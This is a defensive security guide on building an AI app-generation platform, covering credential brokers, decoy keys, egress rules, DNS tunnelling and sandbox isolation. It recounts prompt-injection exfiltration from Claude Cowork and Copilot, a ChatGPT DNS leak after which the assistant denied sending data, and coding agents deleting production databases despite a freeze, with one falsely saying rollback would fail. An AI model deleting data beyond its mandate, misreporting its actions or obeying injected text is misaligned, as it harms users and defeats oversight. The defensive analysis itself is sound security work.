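When generated code has to hold a credential, the platform can make it expire quickly. If a key lasts 15 minutes and a thief copies it at a random moment, it has seven and a half minutes left on average. A short lifetime helps against someone who collects keys to sell or use later. It helps much less against malware such as ChainDrop, which tries stolen credentials immediately. Code that is still running can also obtain the next key.

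Cloudflare describes a system in which a sandbox holds a token that proves its identity and exchanges it for a very short-lived access token. Many outside services don't support such exchanges, so a platform can use them for its own storage, databases and code hosting, and put long-lived keys issued by outside companies behind a broker.

Each project should also have its own credentials. Replit lets users link one account-level secret to several apps. This saves time, but any of those apps can then expose the secret. Copying a project can also share credentials unintentionally. On Replit's older database system, a copied app kept the original's database address and password, so both apps used the same data. Replit shut down these shared databases on June 8, 2026. A platform should give every copied or remixed project new credentials and a new database, and leave other secrets blank.

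A key can also give far more access than its owner realises. In April 2026, an AI coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database of PocketOS, whose software serves car rental companies. According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, PocketOS had created a token only to manage web domains at its hosting company, Railway, but the token gave access to all of Railway's API, including the command to delete stored data. PocketOS said the page where it created the token had no warning of this.

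Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, reports that the agent found the long-lived token on disk and that the company later recovered the database. Railway's website already let users undo a deletion for 48 hours, but its API deleted data immediately. Railway's *Undoable deletes* (2026) announced the same 48-hour delay for the API. The delay limits the damage from mistakes, but a token that could change only domain settings would have prevented the deletion.

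### Replit's deleted database

A similar accident happened at Replit in July 2025 without a stray key. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's agent when it deleted his live database. Fortune (2025) reports that the data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, and SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* reports eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters.

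No attacker took part, and the agent used access that Replit had given it. The preview and the live app used the same database, which SaaStr had not realised, so commands the agent ran while building could destroy customer data. The freeze was only text in the agent's context, and nothing in the database enforced it.

The agent's statements were a poor guide to what had happened. It told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data. It also said it had panicked. A model can produce such an explanation whether or not it matches the cause, so investigators should rely on the harness's record of commands.

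Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion "should never be possible". He announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a mode that lets the agent plan without changing anything. Replit's current documentation says the agent can't modify the production database. The builder's workspace and the published app have separate connection strings, and the agent reads live data through a read-only copy.

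This would have prevented the agent's direct deletion, but two risks remain. The agent can still leak the live records it reads, so the platform should let it read them only when the tenant asks for help with a live problem. The other risk is that publishing applies changes in the development database's structure to production. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the tenant test them on a copy and waits for approval. The florist may not understand what dropping a column means, so the harness should tell her that publishing will erase every customer's phone number, and keep a backup even if she agrees.

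### Testing with decoy keys and searches

A decoy key looks like a real credential but grants no access, and any attempt to use it raises an alarm. The reviewer creates a test tenant and puts a different decoy in each of the eight places in the first table. For the metadata service, the decoy is a test role with no permissions. The reviewer records where they put each decoy, so an alarm shows which place leaked.

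The reviewer then runs a program in the sandbox that collects every file, environment variable and local service response it can read. The program will find the decoys in source files and environment variables, which is why real secrets shouldn't be there. If it finds the decoys from the harness, the metadata service or the chat history, the platform has failed the test. The reviewer should repeat the test during package installation and in the published app, because their settings may differ from the sandbox's.

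To test the broker, the reviewer sets up a server that records the headers it receives and tells the broker to add a decoy to one permitted path on that server. They then check five things:

1. The decoy arrives at the permitted path.
2. A request to any other path fails.
3. A request to a second domain never carries the decoy.
4. If the code sets its own value in the header, the broker replaces it.
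5. A second test tenant's sandbox can't obtain the first tenant's decoy through the broker.

The platform can also leave decoy credentials in real sandboxes permanently. No legitimate program has a reason to use them, so false alarms should be rare. But the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that secrets are safe, because a thief may recognise a decoy or wait before trying it, and code that misuses a real key through the broker doesn't use the decoy at all.

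To find secrets that have already spread, the platform can search each finished JavaScript bundle, build log and snapshot for the exact value of every secret in its store, and for common encoded forms of those values. It should also search for keys that tenants never put in the store. RedHunt Labs combined patterns that match known types of key with a measure of randomness, which picks out strings that don't look like ordinary text. The search tool belongs in the control plane because it needs access to every tenant's secrets. Its reports should give a secret's name and location but not its value.

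The reviewer can check the search by planting one decoy secret in a bundle, one in a log and one in a snapshot. The search should find all three and trigger the platform's procedure for exposed keys. The reviewer then keeps trying a test key that the procedure should revoke, and records how long the key takes to stop working.

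## Controlling what can leave the sandbox

To steal the florist's customer list, hostile code has to read it and then send it out of the sandbox. Whether a hijack becomes a data theft therefore depends on egress, the network traffic leaving the sandbox. Tuttle writes that isolation without egress control "contains the process, not its consequences". A single request is enough to steal the list if the sandbox can connect to any address, but if nothing can leave, a hijack may damage her project while her customers' addresses stay private.

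Anthropic came to a similar view after its exercise with the pasted prompt, where only limits on egress and on the files the agent could read would have stopped the theft.

A platform can't cut the connection entirely, though, because a new project needs packages and the florist's finished shop has to reach a payment company, a courier and a database. NVIDIA lists egress control among its three mandatory controls for coding agents, and recommends allowing only narrow lists of destinations and refusing everything else unless a person approves it.

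### Four levels of access

| Access | What the platform controls | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| No network, including name lookups | Code can't open any connection | Builds, once the packages are in place |
| Allowed destinations only | Which servers the code reaches, but not what it does there | Package installation from the platform's mirror |
| Inspecting proxy | The path, account and content of each request | Previews and published apps that call outside services |
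| Open network with logging | Nothing in advance, though staff can investigate later | Experiments with invented data and no secrets |

The inspecting proxy permits more kinds of traffic than a short list of allowed destinations. But it can control any one service more strictly, because it decrypts and checks requests, while a simple destination filter reads only the server's name.

A team that rents its sandboxes has to choose one of these levels deliberately. Vercel's sandboxes have unrestricted internet access by default, and their strictest setting blocks DNS lookups as well as connections.

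The right level of network access also changes during a project. In a Vercel example, a sandbox starts with full internet access to install packages, loses it before untrusted code runs, regains it to send results after the user approves, and then loses it permanently. This suits a single job with packages the developer trusts, but it suits an app generation platform less well, because install scripts are untrusted code and worms such as ChainDrop run during installation.

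The builder agent also keeps adding packages while the preview is running. If the platform loosens the rules for an installation, hostile code already in the preview gets the same access. The platform can avoid this by installing packages in a separate, short-lived sandbox with no secrets or customer data, then copying them into the preview's sandbox.

### How data leaves through a name lookup

A program that needs a server's address sends the domain name to a DNS resolver, which the cloud provider usually runs. The resolver passes the question on until it reaches the name server responsible for that domain. Whoever owns the domain can run that name server and record every name it receives.

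In DNS tunnelling, hostile code encodes stolen data as text, adds it to the front of a domain the attacker owns, and looks up the resulting name. The resolver delivers the whole name, including the data, to the attacker's name server. The attacker also chooses the address in the reply, so the reply can carry commands back to the code. The sandbox never connects to the attacker's machine, so a firewall that blocks all other connections won't stop the tunnelling if DNS lookups still work.

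Each part of a domain name can hold at most 63 characters, which makes the tunnel slow, but customer records are small. Suppose the florist's 340 records take 100 bytes each. Encoded as text, those 34,000 bytes become about 45,000 characters. At 60 characters per lookup, sending the whole list takes 756 lookups.

### The gap in AgentCore's sandbox mode

AgentCore's Code Interpreter has three network modes. Public mode gives it internet access. VPC mode connects it to a virtual private cloud, a private network the customer controls. AWS had described the third, sandbox mode, as completely isolated.

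BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) shows that code in sandbox mode could still look up public domain names. When the researchers tried to contact their own outside server from the sandbox, the attempt appeared to fail, but the server's log recorded the lookup. AWS asked for proof of two-way communication, so they built a tunnel that gave them a command line inside the sandbox. They used it to copy test files of invented customer data and keys from storage that the interpreter's role could read.

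Unit 42 found the same gap separately. Its researchers noticed that the metadata service supplied an address for uploading logs to S3, Amazon's storage service. Using that address required looking up S3's name, so they tested other names and found that the sandbox could look those up too. Unit 42 adds that customers often give a sandboxed interpreter more powerful permissions than they would give one with internet access, because they trust the isolation.

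AWS deployed a fix on November 1, two months after BeyondTrust's report, and then rolled it back. In December it decided to change the documentation instead. AWS said that the service was working as expected because sandbox mode needed DNS lookups to reach S3, and that customers who wanted complete isolation should use VPC mode. The revised developer guide described "limited external network access" and stated that the interpreter could perform DNS lookups. BeyondTrust published its findings in March 2026, and AWS closed the tunnel in April. A later version of the guide, AWS's *Resource management*, mentions access to S3 but not DNS.

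VPC mode had the same weakness unless the customer added a DNS firewall. In *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, Gebala describes testing all three modes on April 26, 2026. In sandbox mode, outside names no longer resolved, and of the servers he tried, only S3 accepted connections. In VPC mode, an interpreter on a network with no route to the internet could still look up google.com because Amazon's resolver forwarded the query. The lookup failed once Gebala added a firewall that allowed only AWS's own domains. He didn't set up a name server to confirm a complete leak, but forwarded lookups are enough for a DNS tunnel to work.

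Lookups have to go to a trusted resolver that also refuses every name not on the project's list. NVIDIA recommends using only trusted resolvers, but in Gebala's test, Amazon's resolver, which is trustworthy, still passed the query to an outside server.

The environment where ChatGPT runs code had the same gap. It blocked direct internet connections but allowed lookups, according to Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026). After one malicious prompt, data could leak from every later message in the conversation. In a demonstration, a custom assistant posing as a personal doctor sent out a patient's name and its medical assessment. ChatGPT said no when asked whether it had sent the data anywhere. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem, and it finished deploying a fix on February 20, 2026.

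Two large companies with experienced security teams blocked outbound connections but overlooked DNS lookups. A smaller platform should assume it has made the same mistake until a test shows otherwise.

### Files that left through an approved domain

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer and restricts which domains that code can reach. Anthropic's own API has to be one of them. Stricter DNS rules wouldn't have prevented a leak from Cowork, because the files went to that API.

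Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* had described the weakness in October 2025, before Cowork existed. The default network setting in Claude's code environment was labelled "Package managers only", but it also allowed access to Anthropic's API. That API accepts file uploads, and the key sent with an upload determines which account receives it. Injected instructions could supply the attacker's key, so Claude would upload files of up to 30 MB each to the attacker's account. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope, then acknowledged five days later that this had been a mistake.

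In January 2026, two days after Cowork launched, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated the same attack on it. The user gave Cowork a folder of property documents and a Word file with instructions hidden in tiny white text. Cowork uploaded a loan estimate containing financial figures and partial social security numbers to the attacker's account. It never asked the user for approval.

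The filter let the request through because its destination was on the allowlist. Anthropic concluded that an allowlist is better understood as a "capability grant", because allowing a domain allows every function the code can reach there. In this case, that included uploading files to anyone's account.

Anthropic's fix was a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts requests to Anthropic's API and passes only those carrying the machine's own session token, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

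An app generation platform can run this check on the host, where generated code can't tamper with it and the host can match each connection to the sandbox that opened it. A credential broker already performs part of this check when it overwrites a key the code has supplied. But some services identify the account in the URL or request body instead of a header, so the proxy has to check whichever part determines who receives the data.

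### Other permitted paths

A package mirror needs more protection than an ordinary file server. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that in the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, the models' only permitted network path was a proxy for package registries, and that they got out by exploiting a flaw in it. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) recommends treating any internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it faced the internet. Sandboxes should be able to download from the mirror but not call its administration, configuration or token-renewal functions. The mirror itself should connect only to the registries it serves, so that someone who takes it over can't use it to reach the rest of the internet.

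Code hosts and public registries accept uploads as well as downloads. If a sandbox can reach all of GitHub, hostile code can use the attacker's token to upload the florist's customer list to the attacker's repository. The sandbox needs to read only one repository, and the harness can save changes to that repository from outside the sandbox.

Cloud storage carries the same risk. Sonrai Security found that code in AgentCore's sandbox mode could reach S3. Limiting the interpreter's role doesn't stop code from uploading with credentials the attacker supplies. Vercel's rules can limit access to a single S3 bucket, or storage area, which prevents such uploads to other buckets.

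An approved server can pass data to an attacker even when it behaves normally. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports a flaw that the security company AIR found in Vercel Sandbox. Code in the sandbox could send an approved server a specially made certificate, and checking it could cause that server to contact the attacker's server. According to AIR, Vercel said it needed time to work out a fix. AIR had found no sign that attackers had used the flaw. Until a fix exists, the safest response is to allow fewer destinations and keep valuable data out of the sandbox.

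Data can also leave from the user's browser. When a browser displays an image from another site, it sends a request to the image's address, which can contain stolen text. In PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, injected instructions made Microsoft's office agent send messages without approval. When the user opened those messages, images in them could leak data. Willison notes on his weblog that the leaked data could include download links that work without a login, which would give the attacker whole files.

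On the example platform, the builder agent's chat replies and the app preview both appear in the florist's browser, outside the sandbox's firewall. The chat window should never load images from outside addresses. For the preview, the platform can send a content security policy, a header that lists the domains a page may load material from. Generated code could leave this header out, so the platform's preview server has to add it and remove any weaker version.

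### A sample policy for the florist's shop

The platform keeps this policy outside the files the builder agent can edit. The host's firewall, the resolver and the preview server enforce it.

| Line | Rule | What it still lets through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always: refuse any connection that no other line allows | Nothing, if the firewall also refuses everything when the list is empty or missing |
| 2 | Always: refuse internal addresses, the metadata service and other sandboxes, even if an allowed name points there | Requests that an allowed service makes to those addresses for the code |
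| 3 | Always: answer lookups only for names that the current stage allows | Data in lookups under a wildcard entry, if an attacker can run a name server for a subdomain |
| 4 | Installation: download packages from the mirror and use none of its other functions | Hostile packages, and attacks on the mirror's download function |
| 5 | Installation: read this project's repository through the broker | Hostile code and text already in the repository |
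| 6 | Build: no network | Data that a build plugin hides in the finished app, which the platform then publishes |
| 7 | Preview: create charges in the shop's test payment account, through the inspecting proxy | Data in a test charge's description, visible to anyone with access to that account |
| 8 | Production: create charges and book deliveries in the florist's own accounts, through the inspecting proxy | False charges within the set limits, and customer data in a delivery note |
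| 9 | Production: connect to this project's database | Every record the app's login can read, as far as the app itself |
| 10 | Preview and production: let the browser load material only from the app and the payment company | Links a visitor clicks, and anything the page displays |
| 11 | Always: pause a sandbox that sends more than 20 MB an hour to outside services | The 34,000-byte customer list, almost 600 times over |

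No line covers the replies a published app sends to its visitors. A hijacked shop could display its customer list when the attacker opens a certain page, without making any outgoing connection. The database has to limit this leak by restricting what the app's login can read. Previews are public too, which is another reason to fill them with invented records.

Writing the rules for charges and deliveries requires knowing which requests each service needs. The platform can't write separate rules for each of 50,000 tenants, but it can keep a catalogue of common payment, email and delivery services with tested rules for each. If the florist's courier isn't in the catalogue, the harness can ask her whether the shop may send delivery details to that company. Her approval then lets the shop send requests to the courier's whole domain, including any functions that accept another customer's key. The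 platform should record these approvals and add the most frequently approved services to the catalogue first.

### Testing the policy

The reviewer needs a test project, an outside web server and a domain whose name server they control. They run these tests during installation, build, preview and production:

1. Code in the sandbox tries to reach the reviewer's server by name, by numeric address, and by numeric address while giving the name of an allowed domain. It tries both versions of internet addressing, IPv4 and IPv6. The server receives nothing.
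2. The code looks up a unique name under the reviewer's domain. The test passes only if the query never reaches the name server. An error message inside the sandbox proves nothing, as BeyondTrust's first attempt showed.
3. The reviewer empties the list of allowed destinations, then removes it altogether. Both changes block all traffic. Anthropic's sandbox software once treated an empty list as permission to connect anywhere, a fault described in *allowedDomains*.
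4. The code uploads a harmless file to an allowed service with a key from the reviewer's second account. The proxy refuses the request.
5. The code asks the package mirror to fetch a page from the reviewer's server, then calls one of the mirror's administration functions. Both requests fail.
6. The builder agent puts an image from the reviewer's server in a chat reply and on the preview page. The server receives no request when the reviewer opens either one.
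7. The code opens a connection during installation and tries to keep using it after the stage ends. The firewall closes it.

The platform should run the tests on a schedule as well as after its own changes, because a supplier can change the network without notice. A customer who tested AgentCore in early November 2025 might have seen AWS's first fix working, but would have had no protection after AWS withdrew it.

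### Signs of a leak in the logs

A log that records only domain names would have shown nothing wrong in the Cowork case. Anthropic warns that when injected text steers an agent into sending data out, the log shows a successful, authorised request. The proxy should therefore record which sandbox sent each request, the path, the amount of data and an identifier for the receiving account, but never the key itself.

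Unusual behaviour is easier to spot in package traffic because, as GitLab notes, a mirror normally handles short connections and small downloads, and most requests succeed. The table includes GitLab's warning signs for the mirror, along with signs for the other logs.

| Log | Warning sign | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Name lookups | Hundreds of long names under one domain, none of them repeated | A monitoring service that generates unique names |
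| Package mirror | Long connections, large uploads, repeated requests for missing packages, or calls to administration functions | A builder agent that invents package names |
| Inspecting proxy | A receiving account that doesn't belong to the project | A tenant who has just changed accounts |
| Firewall refusals | One sandbox tries many new destinations within minutes | A new package that reports usage statistics |
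| Browser reports of blocked material | An image address on an unknown domain with a long string of random-looking text | A picture the tenant copied from another site |

Staff can set the alert for DNS lookups by sending 340 invented customer records through a test tunnel to their own name server, from a sandbox with the DNS block turned off. The records take 756 lookups to send. Staff should send them once within a minute and once over a full day, because an alert that counts lookups per minute will probably miss the slower leak.

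## Isolating one tenant's running code from another's

Egress rules and a credential broker work only while generated code stays in its sandbox. On the example platform both run on the host, so code that takes over the host can switch off the firewall, read the secrets the broker holds and reach the 49 other tenants there. Platforms use four main mechanisms to prevent this, and they differ in what an attacker has to break to reach the host.

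### What stands between the code and the host

A program can open a file or a network connection only by making a system call, which is a request to the kernel. Linux has more than 300 system calls, and a flaw in the kernel's handling of one can give a hostile program control of the whole machine.

In a container, generated code sends its system calls straight to the host's kernel, though a filter can refuse dangerous ones. Nearly all Linux software runs unchanged, and starting a container takes little more time than starting a program. *Sandlock* (2026), a sandbox that also relies on the host's kernel, adds about 5 milliseconds. The attack surface is every part of the kernel that the filter leaves open.

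gVisor puts a second kernel in between. This kernel is an ordinary program that handles most system calls itself and passes only a limited set of its own to the host. *Tracekit Box* (2026) notes that intercepting calls has a measurable cost. Some software also fails, because gVisor leaves out several risky features. As Andronchik and Lokhmakov found in *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a program that needs io_uring, a fast way to read and write data, gets an error.

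A microVM runs its own complete Linux kernel on simulated hardware. To escape, hostile code usually has to take over this guest kernel and then find a flaw in the virtual machine monitor, the program on the host that simulates the disks and network cards. Firecracker, a widely used monitor, simulates very few devices. According to *SideKernel* (2026), AWS uses it for two of its own services, and E2B and Vercel use it for their sandboxes. A microVM runs most Linux software, but its host has to support hardware virtualisation, which some rented machines don't. Booting its kernel also takes time. *Tracekit Box* chose Firecracker because it starts fast enough to give every job its own machine, and a platform can hide the remaining delay by keeping a few sandboxes ready.

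Several programs can run in a single process, each in its own isolate. Cloudflare Workers uses V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, to keep each program out of the others' memory. Servers usually run JavaScript in Node. Cloudflare says an isolate can start about a hundred times faster than a Node process in a container or virtual machine, and that it uses about a tenth of the memory at startup. But customers can run only JavaScript and WebAssembly, a compact format that many other languages can compile to. An app that depends on the image package sharp can't run there without changes, because sharp contains native code.

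Cloudflare's *Security model* concedes that V8 has a wider attack surface than a virtual machine. To compensate, Cloudflare runs the whole process inside a second sandbox that blocks all direct access to files and the network. A supervisor outside the process hands over an app's code and secrets only when the process presents that app's key, so a compromised process can't list or load every other customer's app.

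### Five products on one server

Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested five products on one physical server with default settings. They counted the different system calls that reached the host while each product ran a short data-analysis script 100 times. They then checked whether code in the sandbox could reach 14 kernel features that attackers have used, and whether 28 probes revealed details of the host.

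| Product | Engine and type | Distinct host calls, heavy load | Calls the filter allows | Risky features reachable, of 14 | Probes that leaked host details, of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrakis | Cloud Hypervisor, microVM | 8 | Not established | 12 | 1 |
| E2B | Firecracker, microVM | 13 | 55 | 7 | 0 |
| microsandbox | libkrun, microVM | 25 | No filter | 11 | 0 |
| gVisor | User-space kernel | 41 | 84 | 5 | 2 |
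| Daytona | runc, container | 62 | No filter | 11 | 10 |

The microVMs made the fewest kinds of host call because their guest kernels handled most of the script's requests. These counts come from only one script, but even an attacker who controls Firecracker's process can make only the 55 calls its filter allows.

A reachable feature is one that responds when code in the sandbox calls it. To exploit it, an attacker also needs a flaw in the running version and a way past any other protections. The danger also depends on which kernel responds. An attacker who exploits io_uring in a container may gain control of the host, but in a microVM they gain control of the guest kernel and still have to escape from the virtual machine. Although microsandbox and Daytona both scored 11, the same features are therefore much more dangerous in Daytona.

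This also explains how arrakis, a microVM product, could score worse than a container. Its default image gives sandboxed code access to /dev/kvm, the device that programs use to create virtual machines. The researchers sent the device three harmless queries and got real responses, but they didn't try to create a virtual machine. Daytona's container blocks that device and two others on the list. Without /dev/kvm, arrakis would score 11. A platform should remove the device because sandboxes rarely need it and it exposes additional complicated code to attackers.

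Daytona's results are not typical of a carefully configured container, because Daytona starts every container in privileged mode, which turns off Docker's standard filter and several other protections. An operator can't restore them without changing Daytona's source code. The containers leaked, among other things, the serial numbers of the host's disks. On a shared platform, an attacker with several free accounts could compare these numbers to learn which of their sandboxes shared a host.

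The study assumes a single operator running untrusted code on their own server. It excludes side channels, attacks between tenants and attacks on the control plane. Its numbers can help a platform choose an engine, but they don't measure how well any of these products would isolate the florist's app from other tenants' apps. A vendor's hosted service may also use different settings from the version people install themselves.

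The researchers also counted flaws published in the two years to May 2026 that could let code escape. They found four in runc, two in Firecracker, one in Cloud Hypervisor and none in gVisor. In the same period, the Linux kernel, which containers share, had about 3,500 published vulnerabilities of all kinds, although code in a container could reach only some of them.

libkrun had no published vulnerabilities at all, but this probably means that few people have looked. Its developers document no fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs to find faults. Firecracker's public code has no fuzzer either, though AWS may run one internally. Of the five engines, only gVisor has continuous public fuzzing. A microVM gives an attacker more to break, while gVisor's testing is easier to verify, so either is a defensible choice for a public platform.

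### How long fixes take to arrive

In almost every case the study examined, the makers of runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor released a fix on the day they announced the flaw. Products built on these engines sometimes took much longer to adopt the fixes. One product, arrakis, had used the same version of Cloud Hypervisor for 471 days and missed 12 releases. One of those releases fixed a flaw that could let code escape to the host, and another fixed a leak of host data.

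Daytona was the weakest product in most of the other tests, but it was up to date here because its standard installation gets runc from Docker. gVisor's developers fixed four recent flaws 165 to 458 days before the public disclosures, so anyone running the latest release was already protected.

E2B's self-hosted version still lacked the fix for one Firecracker flaw at least 44 days after the fix was released. Its users may not have been exposed, because the flaw affects only an optional way of connecting virtual devices that is off by default, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026). An attacker also needs full control of the guest, and running code on the host requires further conditions. E2B doesn't publish which Firecracker version its own cloud service runs.

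A kernel update can take days even when staff start at once, because each host must be empty before it restarts. Suppose the example platform empties four of its 40 hosts at a time and waits for every sandbox to close. If a session can last 24 hours, the update takes up to ten days. If the platform instead gives tenants two hours' notice and then closes their sandboxes, the update takes 20 hours. The florist loses little if the harness has saved her code outside the sandbox. Cloudflare usually has a V8 fix in production within 24 hours, which is a good target for an engine that separates thousands of tenants.

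### Copy Fail and the shared page cache

On April 29, 2026, the security company Theori disclosed a Linux kernel flaw, present since 2017, that shows what tenants risk by sharing a kernel. *Copy Fail* (Im, 2026) explains that Theori researcher Taeyang Lee suspected a weakness in how the kernel's encryption code handled files, and an AI tool, Xint Code, found the flaw in about an hour. Theori reported it on March 23, and developers added the fix to the main Linux source code on April 1.

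When a program reads a file, the kernel keeps a copy in memory, in the page cache, so the next program to read it doesn't have to wait for the disk. Copy Fail let an ordinary program change four bytes at a time in the cached copy of any file it could read, even without permission to write to that file. It worked reliably and didn't depend on timing.

Im's follow-up to *Copy Fail* (May 2026) explains how the attack crossed from one container to another. Container images consist of layers, such as a basic Linux system with Python on top. To save space, a host can store one copy of a layer for every container that uses it, and those containers then also share the cached copies of its files. Normally, when a container writes to a shared file, the system first makes a private copy. Copy Fail bypassed that step, so the other containers sharing the file could read the altered bytes.

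In an ordinary cluster, the attacker has to find a victim on the same host with a layer in common. An app generation platform makes this easy, because it usually starts every sandbox from the same image. On the example platform, a tenant who altered a common library could affect the other 49 sandboxes on the host as soon as they loaded it. The attacker could also use the flaw to alter the cached copy of runc, which starts containers, and so take control of the host.

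A disk scan for altered files would find nothing, because the change existed only in memory. Im says that security software could in principle detect the change by checking the memory of running programs. A patched kernel fixes the flaw, and until the patch arrives, a filter can block the type of connection that Copy Fail uses to reach the encryption code.

MicroVMs block the cross-tenant path because each has its own kernel and therefore its own page cache. Code in the florist's sandbox could still use the flaw to take over its own guest kernel, but the altered bytes would stay in that microVM. CERT/CC's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026) confirms that an attacker can't use the flaw directly to escape from a virtual machine. Im lists gVisor as effective too.

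The sandbox vendor E2B makes the same argument for its product. Srnka (2026), in *E2B Sandboxes Aren't Affected by Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431). Here's why*, adds that E2B's guest kernels never included the affected feature. Any platform that builds its own guest kernel can leave out features its tenants don't need.

Copy Fail is unlikely to be the last such flaw. ExtraHop's *The K8s Attack Surface* names two other recent ones, Dirty Frag and Fragnesia, that can give an attacker control of a host through its shared kernel. A container platform has to patch every host quickly whenever such a flaw appears, whereas a microVM platform can usually treat it as a problem confined to individual sandboxes.

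### A language-level sandbox that failed

Terrarium, an open-source sandbox from the AI company Cohere, relied on the programming language to contain untrusted code. It used Pyodide, a version of Python compiled to WebAssembly, inside a Node process. CERT/CC's *Terrarium contains a vulnerability that allows arbitrary code execution* (2026) describes how code could escape.

Terrarium gave sandboxed code an imitation of the browser object that represents a web page. Its developers made this an ordinary JavaScript object, which is linked to JavaScript's built-in functions. Hostile code could follow those links out of the sandbox and run commands with full privileges in the surrounding container. The flaw was in this added object, not in WebAssembly's memory protection. Anthropic draws a similar lesson from its own products, where a custom proxy failed but gVisor and the virtual machines did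 not.

According to CERT/CC, an attacker who escaped the sandbox could read environment variables, reach databases and internal APIs on the container's network, and perhaps also escape the container. A platform should therefore put a language-level sandbox inside another barrier, and keep secrets and internal services out of reach of both. Cohere fixed the flaw in Terrarium 1.0.1 and then archived the project, so it will get no further fixes.

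### What a separate kernel leaves open

Two tenants in separate microVMs can still affect each other through shared storage. A shared package cache needs the same protection from sandbox writes as the registry mirror. The platform should mount shared files as read-only and give each project its own cache for any files that the generated code writes.

Snapshots can carry data from one tenant to the next. A snapshot saves a sandbox's disk, and sometimes its memory, so that the platform can start copies quickly. If staff make one from a sandbox a tenant has used, every copy may contain that tenant's files. A memory snapshot also preserves the state of the random number generator, so two copies could produce the same login tokens unless the platform resets the generator. It contains the running kernel too, so its copies keep any flaw that kernel had. The platform should make snapshots only from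 clean images and rebuild them after each kernel fix. It should also delete each sandbox after one tenant has used it, rather than reuse it for another.

Even when code runs in a microVM, only the network rules stop one tenant's code from connecting to another's development server over the internal network. Terrarium shows that internal services may be the first thing an attacker tries after an escape.

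Side channels leak information through the hardware that tenants share. In a Spectre attack, a program makes the processor briefly use data that the program isn't allowed to read. The processor discards the result but leaves traces in its cache, and the attacker infers the data by timing later reads. Cloudflare stops the clock while a customer's code runs, to prevent such measurements. *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers*, by Schwarzl and Pedersen, describes an attack that gets round this by using a clock on another server.

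The researchers used one of their own isolates to read a secret from another in Cloudflare's production system. The attack leaked up to 12 bits a second with more than 99% accuracy, while an earlier attack leaked 120 bits an hour. At 12 bits a second, a 40-character key would take about 27 seconds to leak, and the florist's 34,000-byte customer list would take a little over six hours. The researchers kept isolates running for periods ranging from five hours to more than 20. It was easy to get the attacker's program and the victim's app into the same process, because a request from the program to the app usually started the app there.

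Cloudflare's detector moved suspicious programs into their own process only after they finished, and these programs kept running for hours. Cloudflare has since changed the detector, and in September 2025 it added hardware protection around each isolate's memory. It found no sign that anyone had used the published attack. The changes stop that attack, but Schwarzl and Pedersen don't regard either one as a complete answer to Spectre.

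Attacks can also leak data between virtual machines, as one did between Firecracker microVMs in a 2023 experiment cited by Andronchik and Lokhmakov. A platform can reduce the risk by installing processor updates promptly and never letting two tenants use the same processor core at the same time.

Strong isolation also hides what the isolated code does. Anthropic's business customers found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine. A platform therefore needs to collect other records, such as network and broker logs, where generated code can't alter them.

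### How many tenants one escape reaches

Researchers now measure how well AI agents can break out of containers that have planted weaknesses, so a platform should work out in advance who an escape would affect.

Suppose 1,600 of the example platform's 2,000 running sandboxes belong to free accounts and 400 to paying ones. An attacker with a reliable method of breaking isolation can repeat it on every host, using one free account on each.

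| Placement | One escape from a free account | The same escape on every host that free accounts use |
|---|---|---|
| Free and paid together, 50 per host | 49 others, about 10 of them paying | 1,960 others, including all 400 paying |
| Separate hosts, 50 each | 49 others, none paying | 1,568 others, none paying |
| Separate hosts, 25 each | 24 others, none paying | 1,536 others, none paying |

Putting free and paying tenants on separate hosts protects paying tenants from attackers who won't pay or leave a card number. An attacker who buys a subscription can still be placed on a host with 49 paying tenants, and the separation doesn't reduce the number of people one escape affects. Cloudflare separates customers in a similar way on Workers, where a customer on the free plan never shares a process with an enterprise customer.

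Putting fewer sandboxes on each host halves the damage from one escape but barely limits an attacker who can repeat it. The platform has to limit repeated escapes by detecting the first one and fixing the flaw quickly. Repeated escapes would raise the score for tenants reached in the earlier threat ranking from 2 to 3. If the team also raised the likelihood from 2 to 3, the total would be 36 and the threat would move from seventh to fourth.

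The figure of 49 counts only the tenants exposed at a single moment. If sessions last an hour and new tenants replace those who leave, an attacker who stays on a host for eight hours can reach 392 tenants. Rebuilding every host from a clean image each day limits how long an unnoticed attacker can stay. The broker on each host should hold secrets only for the sandboxes running there, and the host should hold no control-plane credential, because an attacker who escaped one sandbox could use it to reach all 50,000 tenants.

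### Choosing a mechanism

| What the platform runs | Suitable isolation | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Builds and previews for the public | One microVM per tenant | The platform updates monitors and guest kernels within days |
| The same, on hosts without hardware virtualisation | gVisor | The platform's templates work without the missing features |
| Published apps in JavaScript or WebAssembly only | Isolates inside a second sandbox | Engine fixes arrive within a day, and free accounts have separate processes |
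| Published apps with native packages | One microVM per app | The platform can afford the extra memory |
| Internal tools, where all users are employees with similar access | Containers with a strict filter | No privileged mode, and kernel fixes arrive within days |
| Small calculations for one of the agent's tools | A language-level sandbox inside a microVM or gVisor | No secrets or internal services within reach |

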